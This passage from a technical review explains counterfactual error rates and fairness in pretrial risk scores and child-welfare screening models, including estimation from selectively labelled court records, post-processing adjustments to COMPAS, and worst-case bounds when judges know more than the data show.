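In the two-group example with y=0 and judges releasing everyone who would not reoffend, J is 17.5 percent in group 1 and 10 percent in group 0. The weights are 0.75 for group 1 and about 0.857 for group 0, so the totals are again 17.5 + 0.75 × 20 = 32.5 percent and 10 + 0.857 × 20 = 27.1 percent.

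Write J, w and C without (a) for the values in the whole population. The balance condition of Coston and colleagues becomes

J − J(a) = C × (w(a) − w).

If the observed rates are equal, then J + w × C = J(a) + w(a) × C(a). Substituting the balance condition leaves w(a) × C = w(a) × C(a), so C(a) = C unless w(a) is zero. The balance condition requires any difference between groups in the share of people both flagged and detained to exactly offset the difference in the weights. That could happen by coincidence, but Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect it.

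They also give a set of independence conditions that together guarantee balance for equalised odds:

- Y ⊥ A: the groups have equal recorded rates of reoffending.
- Y0 ⊥ A: the groups would have equal rates of reoffending if everyone were released.
- D ⊥ A | S, Y0: among people with the same flag and the same Y0, judges detain the same share of each group.
- (Y1, S, D) ⊥ A: the combination of outcome under detention, flag and decision is distributed identically in every group.

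Unequal detention violates the third condition. In the example, judges detained half of the flagged would-be reoffenders in group 1 and a quarter in group 0. This difference also violates the condition on Y, because it makes the recorded rates of reoffending differ, at 20 and 30 percent. Real data may violate the condition on Y before anyone examines the judges' decisions. In ProPublica's data, for example, the recorded rates differed by race. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a violation does not prove that the counterfactual rates differ. However, equal observed rates are then no longer a reason to believe that the counterfactual rates are equal.

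Observed error rates can differ between groups even when the decision does not discriminate. Coston and colleagues describe a school that offers tutoring at random to boys and girls, with a tutor who helps only boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will have a higher observed false positive rate for boys, because some of the boys it correctly flagged passed after being tutored. Detention prevents nearly all new arrests in every group while it lasts, so this problem is smaller for outcomes measured only until the case ends. It could matter more over a two-year follow-up, if time in jail changes later behaviour differently across groups.

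### What equalising the observed rates does

To see how large the effect could be, Coston and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew both potential outcomes. Treatment (D=1) cut each person's risk of the bad outcome by 90 percent. Without treatment, 40 percent of people would have had that outcome, and the risk did not depend on group. But 71 percent of group 1 received the treatment, compared with 40 percent of group 0.

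They started with a model of Y0 and adjusted its scores with a standard method for equalising error rates on recorded outcomes. The method calculates these rates from average scores rather than flags. The false positive rate is the average score among people without the bad outcome, and the false negative rate is one minus the average score among people with it.

| Rate | Before: group 1 | Before: group 0 | After: group 1 | After: group 0 |
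|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed false negative | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Observed false positive | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual false negative | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false positive | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The adjustment removed an observed gap of two points and created counterfactual gaps of six and four points. It also raised the counterfactual false negative rate in both groups. Coston and colleagues conclude that it harmed group 0, whose members were already less likely to receive a helpful treatment and whose high-risk members now had lower scores. In bail decisions, a low score helps the defendant, so this conclusion does not transfer directly. The higher false negative rate would help members of group 0 who would reoffend, and the higher false positive rate would hurt those who would not.

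The size of the gap depended heavily on how well the treatment worked. When it cut risk by 70 percent instead of 90, the counterfactual gaps after adjustment shrank to about one point. Coston and colleagues also tried reweighting the training data until the recorded base rates matched. This made the counterfactual base rates unequal, although they had been equal before.

Mishler and colleagues show the same relationship in a simpler example. A school district already gives tutors to 60 percent of the minority students who need one and 40 percent of the majority students who need one. In both groups, a hypothetical score flags 80 percent of students who fail and 10 percent of those who pass, so its observed error rates are equal. If tutoring does nothing, the score also flags 80 percent of the students in each group who would fail without a tutor. If tutoring always works, their set-up implies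 that the score flags only 38 percent of such students in the minority and 52 percent in the majority. Detention comes close to always working, at least in preventing arrests before the case ends, so equal observed rates are an especially poor guide to counterfactual error rates there.

### The child welfare test

Coston and colleagues also used real records of more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Here D=1 means staff investigated a call, and Y=1 means someone referred the family to the hotline again within six months. The researchers built two models using more than 1,000 features. They trained one on all the calls to predict Y, and the other on only the uninvestigated calls to predict Y0, the outcome without an investigation.

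When the researchers measured both models against recorded outcomes, the Y model looked better and the Y0 model seemed to overestimate risk. The two performed about equally on uninvestigated calls alone. The researchers then estimated how well each model predicted Y0 across all calls, using a method that combines a model of the outcome with a model of the staff's decisions. By that estimate, the Y0 model ranked cases better and was well calibrated, while the Y model underestimated risk.

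Measured against recorded outcomes, the Y0 model appeared poorly calibrated by race. Coston and colleagues attribute this to staff investigating Black families more often, which lowered those families' recorded rate of new referrals. Measured against the estimated Y0, the Y0 model was well calibrated for both Black and white families, while the Y model underestimated risk for both.

In the simulation, the researchers knew the potential outcomes and could check such a ranking against them. The worse model had scored better on recorded outcomes. For the hotline, nobody knows the true Y0 of an investigated family, so the claim that recorded outcomes gave the wrong ranking rests on the assumption that the data contain everything that influenced both the staff's decisions and the families' outcomes. Coston and colleagues consider this plausible because the records include most of what call screeners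 see.

They looked for support in the decisions of social workers, who choose whether to investigate a call, then whether to offer services, and finally whether to place the child outside the home. If workers judge risk competently, estimated risk should be lowest for uninvestigated calls and highest for placements. The Y0 model produced that order, but the Y model assigned more high-risk scores to uninvestigated calls than to any other category.

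If staff investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, they would catch 73 percent of the cases that ended in placement using the Y0 model, but only a little over half using the Y model. The Y0 model ranked a case that ended in placement above one that did not 62 percent of the time. The Y model did so 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

This check is limited because the features included the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, which made some agreement with their later decisions likely. However, both models had the same inputs, and only one model's output agreed with those decisions. A similar check using judges' detention decisions would be harder to defend, because it would treat those decisions as evidence of true risk when their fairness is in dispute.

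### Use in medicine and in risk modelling

Medical researchers have adopted the same definitions, since doctors also treat the patients they consider most at risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses Y0 to judge calibration, because a model that correctly predicts risk without treatment can appear to overestimate it once doctors act on the predictions. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) extends the two error rates to groups defined by several characteristics at once. A score could have equal error rates by race and by sex but still make more errors for Black women. *FairLogue* (2026), a software toolkit for clinical models, compares error rates across such groups and randomly reassigns group labels to see how large a gap could arise by chance.

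Models of recorded outcomes nevertheless remain more common, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Such models can fail when decisions change. If a county begins to release more people, new arrests will rise among defendants with the same features, even if their risk on release stays the same, and a model fitted to the old records will underestimate those arrests. Liu and colleagues also cite Koepke and Robinson's warning about "zombie predictions", which overestimate risk because they ignore recent reforms. A model of Y0 can also go out of date. If a court starts sending reminders to everyone it releases, Y0 itself will change because fewer people will miss their court dates.

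## Estimating and equalising these error rates from court records

Researchers can estimate a counterfactual error rate by using the behaviour of released people to infer what similar detained people would have done if released. Mishler and colleagues set out three assumptions that make this possible. As before, X stands for a person's recorded features.

- **Consistency**, Y = D × Y1 + (1−D) × Y0: the record of a released person shows what that person does on release. One defendant's release must not change what another defendant does. Releasing two burglary partners together could violate this if neither would offend alone.
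- **Positivity**, P(D=1 | A, X, S) ≤ 1 − δ for some δ above zero: judges release at least some people of every kind. If a court detains everyone charged with murder, its records cannot show what people facing that charge do on release.
- **No unmeasured confounding**, Y0 ⊥ D | A, X, S: among people of the same race with the same recorded features and the same flag, whom the judge releases is unrelated to what they would do if released.

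Analysts can partly check positivity by estimating each person's chance of detention. In the Allegheny County hotline data, Mishler and colleagues dropped the roughly 20 percent of calls that staff were almost certain to investigate, and their results changed little when they put those calls back. Leaving out people whom judges always detain does little harm, because a score would not change those decisions. However, the error rates then apply only to the remaining defendants.

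Nobody can test for unmeasured confounding in the same way, because the test would require Y0 for detained people. Releasing people by lottery would rule it out. Mishler and colleagues consider the assumption of no unmeasured confounding more plausible, when there is no lottery, if judges rely heavily on the score or the score already predicts Y0 well. The assumption fails if judges act on information about risk that is missing from the data.

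### From the definition to a formula

Let μ0 = P(Y=1 | A, X, S, D=0). This is the recorded rate of reoffending among released people of a given race with given features and a given flag. Let E[·] stand for an average. For group a, the counterfactual false positive rate is P(S=1 | Y0=0, A=a), and five steps turn it into something that court records can supply:

1. By the definition of a conditional probability, it equals P(S=1, Y0=0 | A=a) / P(Y0=0 | A=a).
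2. This equals E[S(1−Y0) | A=a] / E[1−Y0 | A=a], because S(1−Y0) is 1 for flagged people who would not reoffend and 0 for everyone else.
3. Averaging first within each kind of person and then across kinds gives the same totals, so P(Y0=1 | A, X, S) can replace Y0 in both places.
4. No unmeasured confounding makes this probability the same for released people as for everyone of that kind, so it equals P(Y0=1 | A, X, S, D=0). Positivity ensures that such released people exist.
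5. By consistency, Y0 is the recorded outcome for released people, so the probability is μ0.

The result is

P(S=1 | Y0=0, A=a) = E[S(1−μ0) | A=a] / E[1−μ0 | A=a].

The same steps give E[(1−S)μ0 | A=a] / E[μ0 | A=a] for the counterfactual false negative rate. Only released people contribute to μ0, but the averages include everyone in the group.

A second version uses a model of the judges' decisions instead. Let π = P(D=1 | A, X, S) be the chance of detention. Among people of one kind, judges release a share 1−π, and a share 1−μ0 of those have no new arrest. The average of (1−D)(1−Y) is therefore (1−π)(1−μ0), and dividing by 1−π leaves 1−μ0. The false positive rate becomes

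E[S(1−D)(1−Y)/(1−π) | A=a] / E[(1−D)(1−Y)/(1−π) | A=a].

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. If judges release one in four people of a certain kind, each released person counts as four.

### A worked example

In one group of 1,000 defendants from the earlier example, the score flags 280 of the 400 who would reoffend if released and 120 of the 600 who would not. This time, judges detain half of the flagged defendants and a tenth of the unflagged ones. Within each of these two sets, their choices are unrelated to who would reoffend.

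| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 400 | 600 |
| Released | 200 | 540 |
| Released and rearrested | 140 | 108 |
| Released and not rearrested | 60 | 432 |
| Weight, 1/(1−π) | 2 | 1.11 |
| Not rearrested, after weighting | 120 | 480 |

Among released people with no new arrest, 60 of 492 (12.2 percent) are flagged. After weighting, this becomes 120 of 600, or 20 percent, which is the true counterfactual false positive rate. The same weights correct the false negative rate from 108 of 248 (43.5 percent) among released people to the true rate of 30 percent.

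Using the recorded outcomes of all 1,000 people would produce an error in the other direction. If detention prevents every new arrest, 752 people have no new arrest on record, and 260 of them are flagged. The observed false positive rate is then 34.6 percent. An analyst could report 12 percent or 35 percent for the same score, depending on whether the calculation left detained people out or counted them as not rearrested.

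### Combining the two models

In real data an analyst has to estimate both μ0 and π, and either model can be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both. It replaces each person's Y0 with

φ = μ0 + (1−D)/(1−π) × (Y − μ0).

For a detained person, φ is the outcome model's prediction. For a released person, φ is the prediction plus the person's weight times the prediction error (observed outcome minus prediction). The estimated false positive rate for group a is the sum of S(1−φ) over its members divided by the sum of (1−φ).

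Suppose the outcome model estimates the risk of flagged people at 50 percent when it is really 70 percent. The 200 detained people each receive a φ of 0.5, for a total of 100. The 140 released people with a new arrest each receive 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, for a total of 210. The 60 released people without one each receive 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, for a total of −30. The sum is 280, the correct number of would-be reoffenders, although an individual φ, which can be 1.5 or −0.5, has no sensible meaning.

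The next table gives the estimated false positive rate when one or both models are wrong about flagged people and both are right about everyone else.

| Risk in the outcome model | Chance of release in the decision model | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (right) | 50% (right) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 50% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 29.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
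| 70% (right) | 80% (wrong) | 20.0% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| 50% (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 29.4% | 13.5% | 23.8% |

In the last row the estimator is wrong, but less so than either method alone, because its error depends on the two models' errors multiplied together. The outcome model is 20 points too low and the weight is 37.5 percent too small. For 400 people, the error is 0.20 × 0.375 × 400 = 30, so the estimator counts 250 would-be reoffenders instead of 280.

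The multiplication also helps when neither model is badly wrong but the errors of both shrink slowly as data is added. The error of a flexible machine-learning model may shrink only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Mishler and colleagues proved that if both models' errors shrink at that rate, the error of the doubly robust estimator shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as much data. To get this result, the analyst fits the two models on one part of the data, computes the averages on another, then swaps the parts and combines the results. In 500 simulated runs at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000, adjusted scores built with the doubly robust estimator approached the best possible adjusted score at the square-root rate, while those built with an outcome model alone approached it more slowly.

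The "doubly robust" method gives less protection than its name can suggest. If judges act on something missing from the data, both models omit it, and neither more records nor better software will help. The estimate can also be unstable when releases are rare. If judges release one in 40 people of some kind, each released person counts as 40, and a single new arrest can change the estimate a lot. Analysts usually cap such weights, which makes the estimate steadier but somewhat biased.

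### Changing flags to equalise the error rates

After estimating both error rates for each group, a developer can adjust the score to equalise each rate across groups. Mishler and colleagues adapted a 2016 method that Hardt, Price and Srebro had designed for recorded outcomes. The adapted method does not change the original formula. It changes some flags at random, with probabilities that depend only on a person's race and original flag, so a court can apply it to a commercial tool whose formula is secret.

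Let t(a, s) be the chance that a person in group a with original flag s ends up with a flag. With two groups and two flag values, there are four such numbers. The chance of adding a flag is t(a, 0), and the chance of removing one is 1 − t(a, 1). If F(a) and N(a) are the original counterfactual false positive and false negative rates, the new rates are

- false positive: t(a, 0) × (1 − F(a)) + t(a, 1) × F(a)
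- false negative: (1 − t(a, 0)) × N(a) + (1 − t(a, 1)) × (1 − N(a)).

The method then chooses the four numbers to make the loss as small as possible. If S′ is the adjusted flag, the loss is

w₊ × P(S′=1, Y0=0) + w₋ × P(S′=0, Y0=1),

where the weights w₊ and w₋ express how bad each kind of mistake is. Two constraints apply: the gap between groups in false positive rates must stay within one chosen limit, and the gap in false negative rates within another. The loss and both gaps are linear in the four numbers, so this is a linear programme, a standard problem that software solves quickly. A solution always exists, because flagging everyone or nobody gives both groups the same error rates.

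### Results for COMPAS

Mishler and colleagues tried the method on ProPublica's Broward County data, using 5,278 defendants, 3,175 Black and 2,103 white. They counted a score of 5 or more as a flag. The data do not include pretrial release decisions, so the researchers treated the 3,645 people who left jail within three days of arrest as released and the other 1,633 as detained, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. The recorded features were sex, age group, number of prior crimes, and whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour. They gave both kinds of mistake equal weight and limited the gap between Black and white defendants in each error rate to five percentage points.

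| Counterfactual measure | COMPAS: Black | COMPAS: white | Adjusted: Black | Adjusted: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| False negative rate | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The false positive gap shrank from 19 points to 3, and the false negative gap from 23 points to 5. (These gaps are calculated from the rates, because the paper's table appears to swap its two rows of differences.) The 95 percent intervals are wide enough that one adjusted gap could be 10 points and the other 12. The loss with equal weights, which is the share of people the score misclassifies, rose from 36 to 39 percent.

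The method removed 9 percent of Black defendants' flags and added flags to 23 percent of white defendants who had none. Together these changes affected 9 percent of all scores. The new false positive rate for Black defendants is therefore 0.91 × 0.43 = 0.39, and the new false negative rate for white defendants is 0.77 × 0.53 = 0.41.

The estimates for the original score are all within about five percentage points of ProPublica's observed rates, so replacing Y with an estimate of Y0 barely changes the finding of unequal error rates in these data. The two-year follow-up probably explains much of the similarity, since many people who spent more than three days in jail were released in time to reoffend within that period. The similarity could also arise because the adjustment uses only four features and can correct only for differences they capture. Mishler and colleagues say that, without consulting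 experts on the local courts, they cannot easily judge whether the assumptions of positivity and no unmeasured confounding hold, and they "resist drawing strong substantive conclusions about COMPAS".

### Random reclassification by race

Even if every assumption held, the adjustment would be hard to justify to the people it affects. Suppose two white men with identical records both score 4. A random draw may flag one and not the other, though nothing about either man has changed, and the judge will take the flag as information about the man flagged. A Black man with the same score would not face a draw, so his score would stay low.

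The adjustment is random because the method uses only race and a yes-or-no flag. A developer with the full 1-to-10 scale could set a different cut-off for each group, which would reduce or remove the randomness but would still treat people with the same score differently by race. In the COMPAS results, the false positive rate fell by 4 points for Black defendants and rose by 18 for white defendants, so the gap closed mostly because the adjusted score wrongly flagged more white defendants who would not reoffend.

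A court that considers needless detention worse than a missed offence could give false positives more weight. But because the method has only four numbers to choose, unequal weights can make the score useless. Mishler and colleagues showed this with a model trained on the child-welfare calls. The model flagged the riskiest quarter, and its gaps were already small, at about 2 and 9 points. They limited each gap to one point. The method then removed nearly every flag when false positives counted more than 1.5 times as much as false negatives, and flagged everyone when false negatives counted more than twice as much as false positives. Both results satisfy counterfactual equalised odds, so meeting the criterion does not guarantee that a score distinguishes between people.

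### Correcting with released people only

If a developer equalises error rates among released people without modelling Y0, the counterfactual error rates can become unequal. In the worked example, let group 1 be the 1,000 defendants above, and let group 0 be identical except that judges detain a quarter of its flagged members instead of half. Among group 0's released people with no new arrest, 90 of 522 have a flag, or 17.2 percent, compared with 12.2 percent in group 1. The score appears too lenient towards group 1, although the counterfactual false positive rate is 20 percent in both groups. The developer could close the apparent gap by randomly flagging about 6 percent of group 1's unflagged members, but this would raise group 1's counterfactual false positive rate to 24.6 percent, further harming the group whose flagged members judges had treated more harshly.

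Kallus and Zhou use the term "residual unfairness" for the gap that remains after such a correction. In the pretrial setting, it is the difference between groups in how far the released-only rate falls below the true rate. Here the shortfall is 7.4 points in group 1 and 2.8 points in group 0, which leaves a gap of 4.6 points. Kallus and Zhou attribute the problem to earlier decisions that gave one group the benefit of the doubt more than the other.

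They tested the idea on New York's stop-and-frisk records, which describe only people whom police stopped. They fitted a model that estimates whether a search would find an illegal weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people stopped, it would wrongly target 11 percent of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and police precinct.

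| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted: among those stopped | Innocent people wrongly targeted: citywide estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White | 11% | 11% |

Equalising both error rates instead of one narrowed the citywide range, but it still ran from 15 percent for white people to 22 percent for white Hispanic people. The citywide figures depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble residents in every other feature in the model. Those features include officers' recorded reasons for suspicion, which are presumably much rarer among people who were not stopped. The results are good evidence that equal error rates in the selected data need not be equal in the population, but weaker evidence about the size of each gap.

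Court files usually describe detained people as well as released ones, so researchers who study bail can often estimate each person's chance of release directly and use the inverse weights from the formula above. Kallus and Zhou recommend this whenever the data include the people whose outcomes are missing.

### Training a fair predictor directly

Post-processing can use only the information in the original flag. Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *FADE*, instead build a new score as a weighted sum of several predictors, which can include an existing score such as COMPAS. Write b₁, b₂ and so on for these predictors and β₁, β₂ and so on for their weights. The method chooses the weights to minimise

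E[(Σ βₖbₖ − φ)²] + Σ λⱼ(gap j)².

The first term is the average squared error in predicting Y0, using φ in place of the missing outcome. The second adds a penalty for each unwanted difference between groups, such as a difference in average scores among people who would not reoffend. The developer chooses the size of each penalty, λⱼ. A larger λⱼ makes the difference smaller, usually with some loss of accuracy.

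The gap of the combined score is the same weighted sum of the separate predictors' gaps, so the best weights have an exact formula. If b is the list of predictors and mⱼ is the list of their gaps on measure j, then

β = (E[bbᵀ] + Σ λⱼmⱼmⱼᵀ)⁻¹ E[φb].

This formula is so quick to compute that Mishler and Kennedy trained and compared 1,331 versions of a score in under ten seconds on a 2013 laptop. A developer can therefore see the whole range of results before choosing a balance between accuracy and equality. Two people with the same inputs also always get the same score, because the formula doesn't use a random draw.

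In a simulation with known potential outcomes, Mishler and Kennedy started from the most accurate combination of predictors. Its average scores differed between groups by 0.10 among people with Y0=0 and by 0.08 among people with Y0=1. Penalties reduced these gaps to 0.01 and 0.02, while the squared error stayed at 0.07. They then applied the method to ProPublica's data, using only age group and number of prior arrests as features. The table compares COMPAS with some of the individual predictors and with the most accurate combination before any penalty.

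| Score | Squared error | Gap among people who would not reoffend | Gap among people who would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Best combination, no penalty | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the penalised versions had smaller gaps than COMPAS and were also more accurate. The developer could reduce any one gap to zero with little loss of accuracy. Mishler and Kennedy repeated the analysis with recorded outcomes and reached largely the same conclusions, as one would expect if Y and the estimated Y0 differ little in these data.

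The comparison may make COMPAS look worse than it is, because Mishler and Kennedy divided its scores by ten and treated the results as probabilities. A score of 10 became a prediction that the person was certain to reoffend, although Northpointe's scores are only ranks. The conversion adds to the squared error, and it spreads the scores widely, which can enlarge any difference in averages.

Giving everyone the same prediction closes every gap and has a squared error only 0.02 higher than that of COMPAS. A penalised score can therefore look both fair and reasonably accurate while doing little to separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. A judge would need to know how well such a score ranks defendants before preferring it.

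### Searching among equally accurate models

Both methods so far require someone to decide how large a gap is acceptable or how heavily to penalise it. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) starts from accuracy instead. Many models can predict about equally well overall and still disagree about individuals. The paper defines the set of good models as those whose average error is no more than a chosen percentage above an existing tool's, then searches this set for the smallest and largest gaps between groups.

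The purpose of equalising error rates is partly legal. Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that burdens one racial group more than another can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate, unless a legitimate need justifies it. The need for accuracy can't justify a model's gap in error rates between groups if an equally accurate model has a smaller gap.

The method uses an outcome model like μ0, fitted to the cases with known results, for people whose outcomes are missing. It therefore needs positivity and no unmeasured confounding, and its basic form lacks the second model that makes an estimator doubly robust. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova tested it on 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9 percent led to a loan. They simulated the funding decisions and defaults so that every applicant's outcome was known. For every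 method they compared, checking the models on funded applicants alone understated the gaps between applicants from poorer and richer regions.

They also audited COMPAS against logistic regressions that used only age and number of prior offences, and whose average error was allowed to be up to 1 percent above that of COMPAS. The figures below are average scores for Black defendants minus average scores for white defendants.

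| Difference in average score | Smallest among good models | Largest among good models | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Recorded reoffenders | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Recorded non-reoffenders | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS had a larger gap than any good model on all three measures, but no good model removed the last two gaps. Any model in this family that is about as accurate as COMPAS would give Black non-reoffenders higher scores, on average, than white non-reoffenders.

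The method can handle selective labels, but this audit did not use that feature. ProPublica's data lack defendants who remained incarcerated, some of the people the court treated most severely, and Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova had neither features nor outcomes for them. They also assumed that time in jail did not affect later reoffending, citing an earlier audit that reached equivalent conclusions with counterfactual outcomes. The audit gives good reason to ask why COMPAS has such large gaps, but it measures only observed gaps.

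### Comparing release decisions at equal risk

An estimate of risk on release can also be used to examine the court's decisions. In *Racial bias as a multi-stage, multi-actor problem*, Grossman, Nyarko and Goel studied 4,809 cases against American citizens in one federal district court between 2009 and 2019. The court released 73 percent of white defendants at some point before trial, compared with 52 percent of Hispanic and 48 percent of Black defendants. Grossman and colleagues asked how much of this difference remained among defendants with the same estimated risk.

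Grossman and colleagues measured risk with the criminal-history part of the Pretrial Risk Assessment, the federal courts' own tool, and adjusted for nothing else. They argue that only danger and the chance of missing court should count, because those are the only accepted grounds for detention here. Many studies of discrimination instead adjust for every recorded feature, to find out whether a judge treats otherwise identical people differently by race. If a court detains people for reasons unrelated to risk, and those reasons are more common in one group, adjusting for them hides the burden on that group.

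At equal estimated risk, Hispanic defendants were 6 percentage points less likely than white defendants to be released at any stage, and 13 points less likely at the initial hearing. Black and white defendants of similar risk were released at comparable rates overall. At the initial hearing, Black defendants were 3 points less likely than white defendants to be released, a difference that could be due to chance.

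Most of the disparity in detention between Hispanic and white defendants came from prosecutors' requests. Federal courts detained 98 percent of defendants when prosecutors asked for detention at the initial hearing, and released 92 percent when they did not. Prosecutors asked for detention 12 percentage points more often for Hispanic defendants than for white defendants of similar risk. Federal law entitles prosecutors to a detention hearing for certain charges, including many drug offences, and Hispanic defendants faced such charges more often. Accounting for this entitlement reduced the difference to 7 points. An analysis of error rates in the risk score would not have revealed this source of disparity.

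A court can treat people of equal risk identically and still detain people with the same Y0 at different rates across groups. Suppose some defendants have a 60 percent chance of reoffending and the rest have a 30 percent chance, and a court detains exactly those at 60 percent. Half of one group and a quarter of another are at the higher risk. Among those who would not reoffend, the court detains 36 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second. Grossman and colleagues consider comparing people of equal risk closer to legal doctrine, because courts have accepted policies that rank people by estimated risk and apply one threshold. A judge can act on risk but cannot know Y0. A defendant who would not reoffend may still object that belonging to a higher-risk group makes detention more likely.

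This comparison must also rely on selective labels. If prosecutors and judges correctly identified the more dangerous people among those with the same score, for example from evidence of gang membership, part of the disparity could reflect real differences in risk. Grossman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the full federal score, the PSA and a model of their own, and got qualitatively similar results. This makes it less likely that the choice of score produced the finding, but none of these measures includes information missing from the files.

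Grossman and colleagues examined that possibility more directly by estimating what would have happened if the court had also released everyone with a criminal-history score of 4 or less. About 750 more people would have gone free, and there would have been about 100 more arrests, missed court dates or revoked releases. The researchers then assumed that, because of unrecorded information, the newly released people's odds of such an event were ten times higher than the model predicted. Under that assumption, the estimate rose to about 350 additional events.

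## What can be concluded when judges know more than the records show

At a bail hearing, a judge watches the defendant, listens to the lawyers and learns what the police say happened. A court dataset records only a charge code, a criminal history and a few personal details. Suppose two men with the same record face the same assault charge, but the police describe a bar fight in one case and repeated threats against a former partner in the other. A judge may release the first man and detain the second, and the dataset will then contain two identical rows with different decisions. If the threats also make the second man more likely to reoffend, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding fails.

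### Information that never reaches the dataset

Judges typically have bail reports with much more information than public data contain, as Steging and Zbiegień point out about their Pennsylvania cases. Judges also respond to things that are not in any report. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2023), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, found that the defendant's face alone matters greatly in a judge's decision to jail them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, surveyed bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city about setting money bail. Some judges gave great weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, which the local risk score did not use.

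Hidden information biases the estimates only if it is related to both the judge's decision and Y0. If a judge detains people because of their faces, and faces are unrelated to reoffending, the decisions are unjust but don't bias an estimate of Y0, because among people with the same record the judge is in effect choosing at random.

Court records can't show which situation holds. In the worked example, judges detained 200 of the 400 people whom the score flagged. The records would be the same whether all 200 would have reoffended on release or none would have.

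### Which way the estimates err

Judges are usually expected to detain people who are riskier than their records suggest. In the worked example, 70 percent of released flagged people and 20 percent of released unflagged people had a new arrest. The estimated counterfactual false positive rate of 20 percent assumes that detained people have the same risks. Suppose their true risks are 85 and 35 percent. Then the number who would not reoffend is 30 instead of 60 among the 200 detained flagged people, and 39 instead of 48 among the 60 detained unflagged people. The true false positive rate would then be 90/561, or 16 percent.

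Correcting for extra risk among flagged people lowers the false positive rate, because more of the flags were right. Correcting for extra risk among unflagged people raises it slightly, because it leaves fewer people who would not reoffend. The first correction has the larger effect here because judges detained more than three times as many flagged people as unflagged people. The standard estimate therefore overstates the score's false positive rate. The false negative rate falls only from 30 to 29.4 percent.

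This reasoning assumes that judges use their extra information well, and Angelova and colleagues found that most do not. In their study, 90 percent of judges did worse when they overrode the risk score than the score would have done at the same release rate. Nearly 70 percent did no better than random choice. The researchers also built a model to predict judges' decisions from recorded information alone. The most skilled 10 percent of judges outperformed this model, which suggests that they had useful information that was not in the records. The others did worse than the model, as if the extra information had only added noise.

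Other people's cases were one source of noise. After hearing that a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, less skilled judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in outcomes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, likewise concluded that judges seem to treat noise as signal. If so, released people are a better guide to detained people than is usually expected. If judges are worse than chance at picking out dangerous people, the bias reverses. An analyst who knows only that judges see more than the records contain therefore can't be sure of the direction of the bias.

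### Worst-case bounds

One response is to assume nothing about detained people and work out every value the error rate could take. Let u be the number of the 200 detained flagged people who would not reoffend if released, and let v be the same number for the 60 detained unflagged people. Among released people with no new arrest, 60 have a flag and 432 do not. The counterfactual false positive rate is therefore

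(60 + u) / (492 + u + v).

The false positive rate is lowest when every detained flagged person would reoffend and no detained unflagged person would. Then u = 0 and v = 60, and the rate is 60/552, or 10.9 percent. It is highest in the reverse case, when u = 200 and v = 0, and the rate is 260/692, or 37.6 percent. Statisticians call these two values worst-case bounds. By the same calculation, the false negative rate is between 24.1 and 54.5 percent.

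The bounds hold no matter how judges made their decisions, but they are too wide to be very useful. They would be narrower in a court that detained fewer people. If judges had detained a tenth as many from each set, and released people had reoffended at the same rates, the false positive rate would lie between 19.2 and 22.0 percent.

An analyst may be willing to assume that detained flagged people have a risk between 70 percent, the figure for released flagged people, and 85 percent, and that detained unflagged people have a risk between 20 and 35 percent. Then u lies between 30 and 60, v lies between 39 and 48, and the false positive rate lies between 15.8 and 20.3 percent. These assumptions narrow the range of possible false positive rates from 27 percentage points to less than 5.

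### Gaps between groups

An analyst comparing two groups has to bound the rate in each. The two groups in the earlier example differ only in the share of flagged members whom judges detain, which is half in group 1 and a quarter in group 0.

| Assumption about detained people | False positive rate, group 1 | False positive rate, group 0 | Group 1 minus group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk as released people with the same flag | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 points |
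| Risk of 70–85% if flagged, 20–35% if not | 15.8–20.3% | 17.9–20.3% | −4.5 to +2.4 points |
| No restriction | 10.9–37.6% | 15.5–30.5% | −19.7 to +22.1 points |

With either range of assumptions, the intervals for the two groups overlap, so the score could be harsher on either group. The rates may still differ, but the data and the assumption together cannot determine which is higher. If one group's whole interval had been above the other's, they would have determined which rate was higher, but not by how much.

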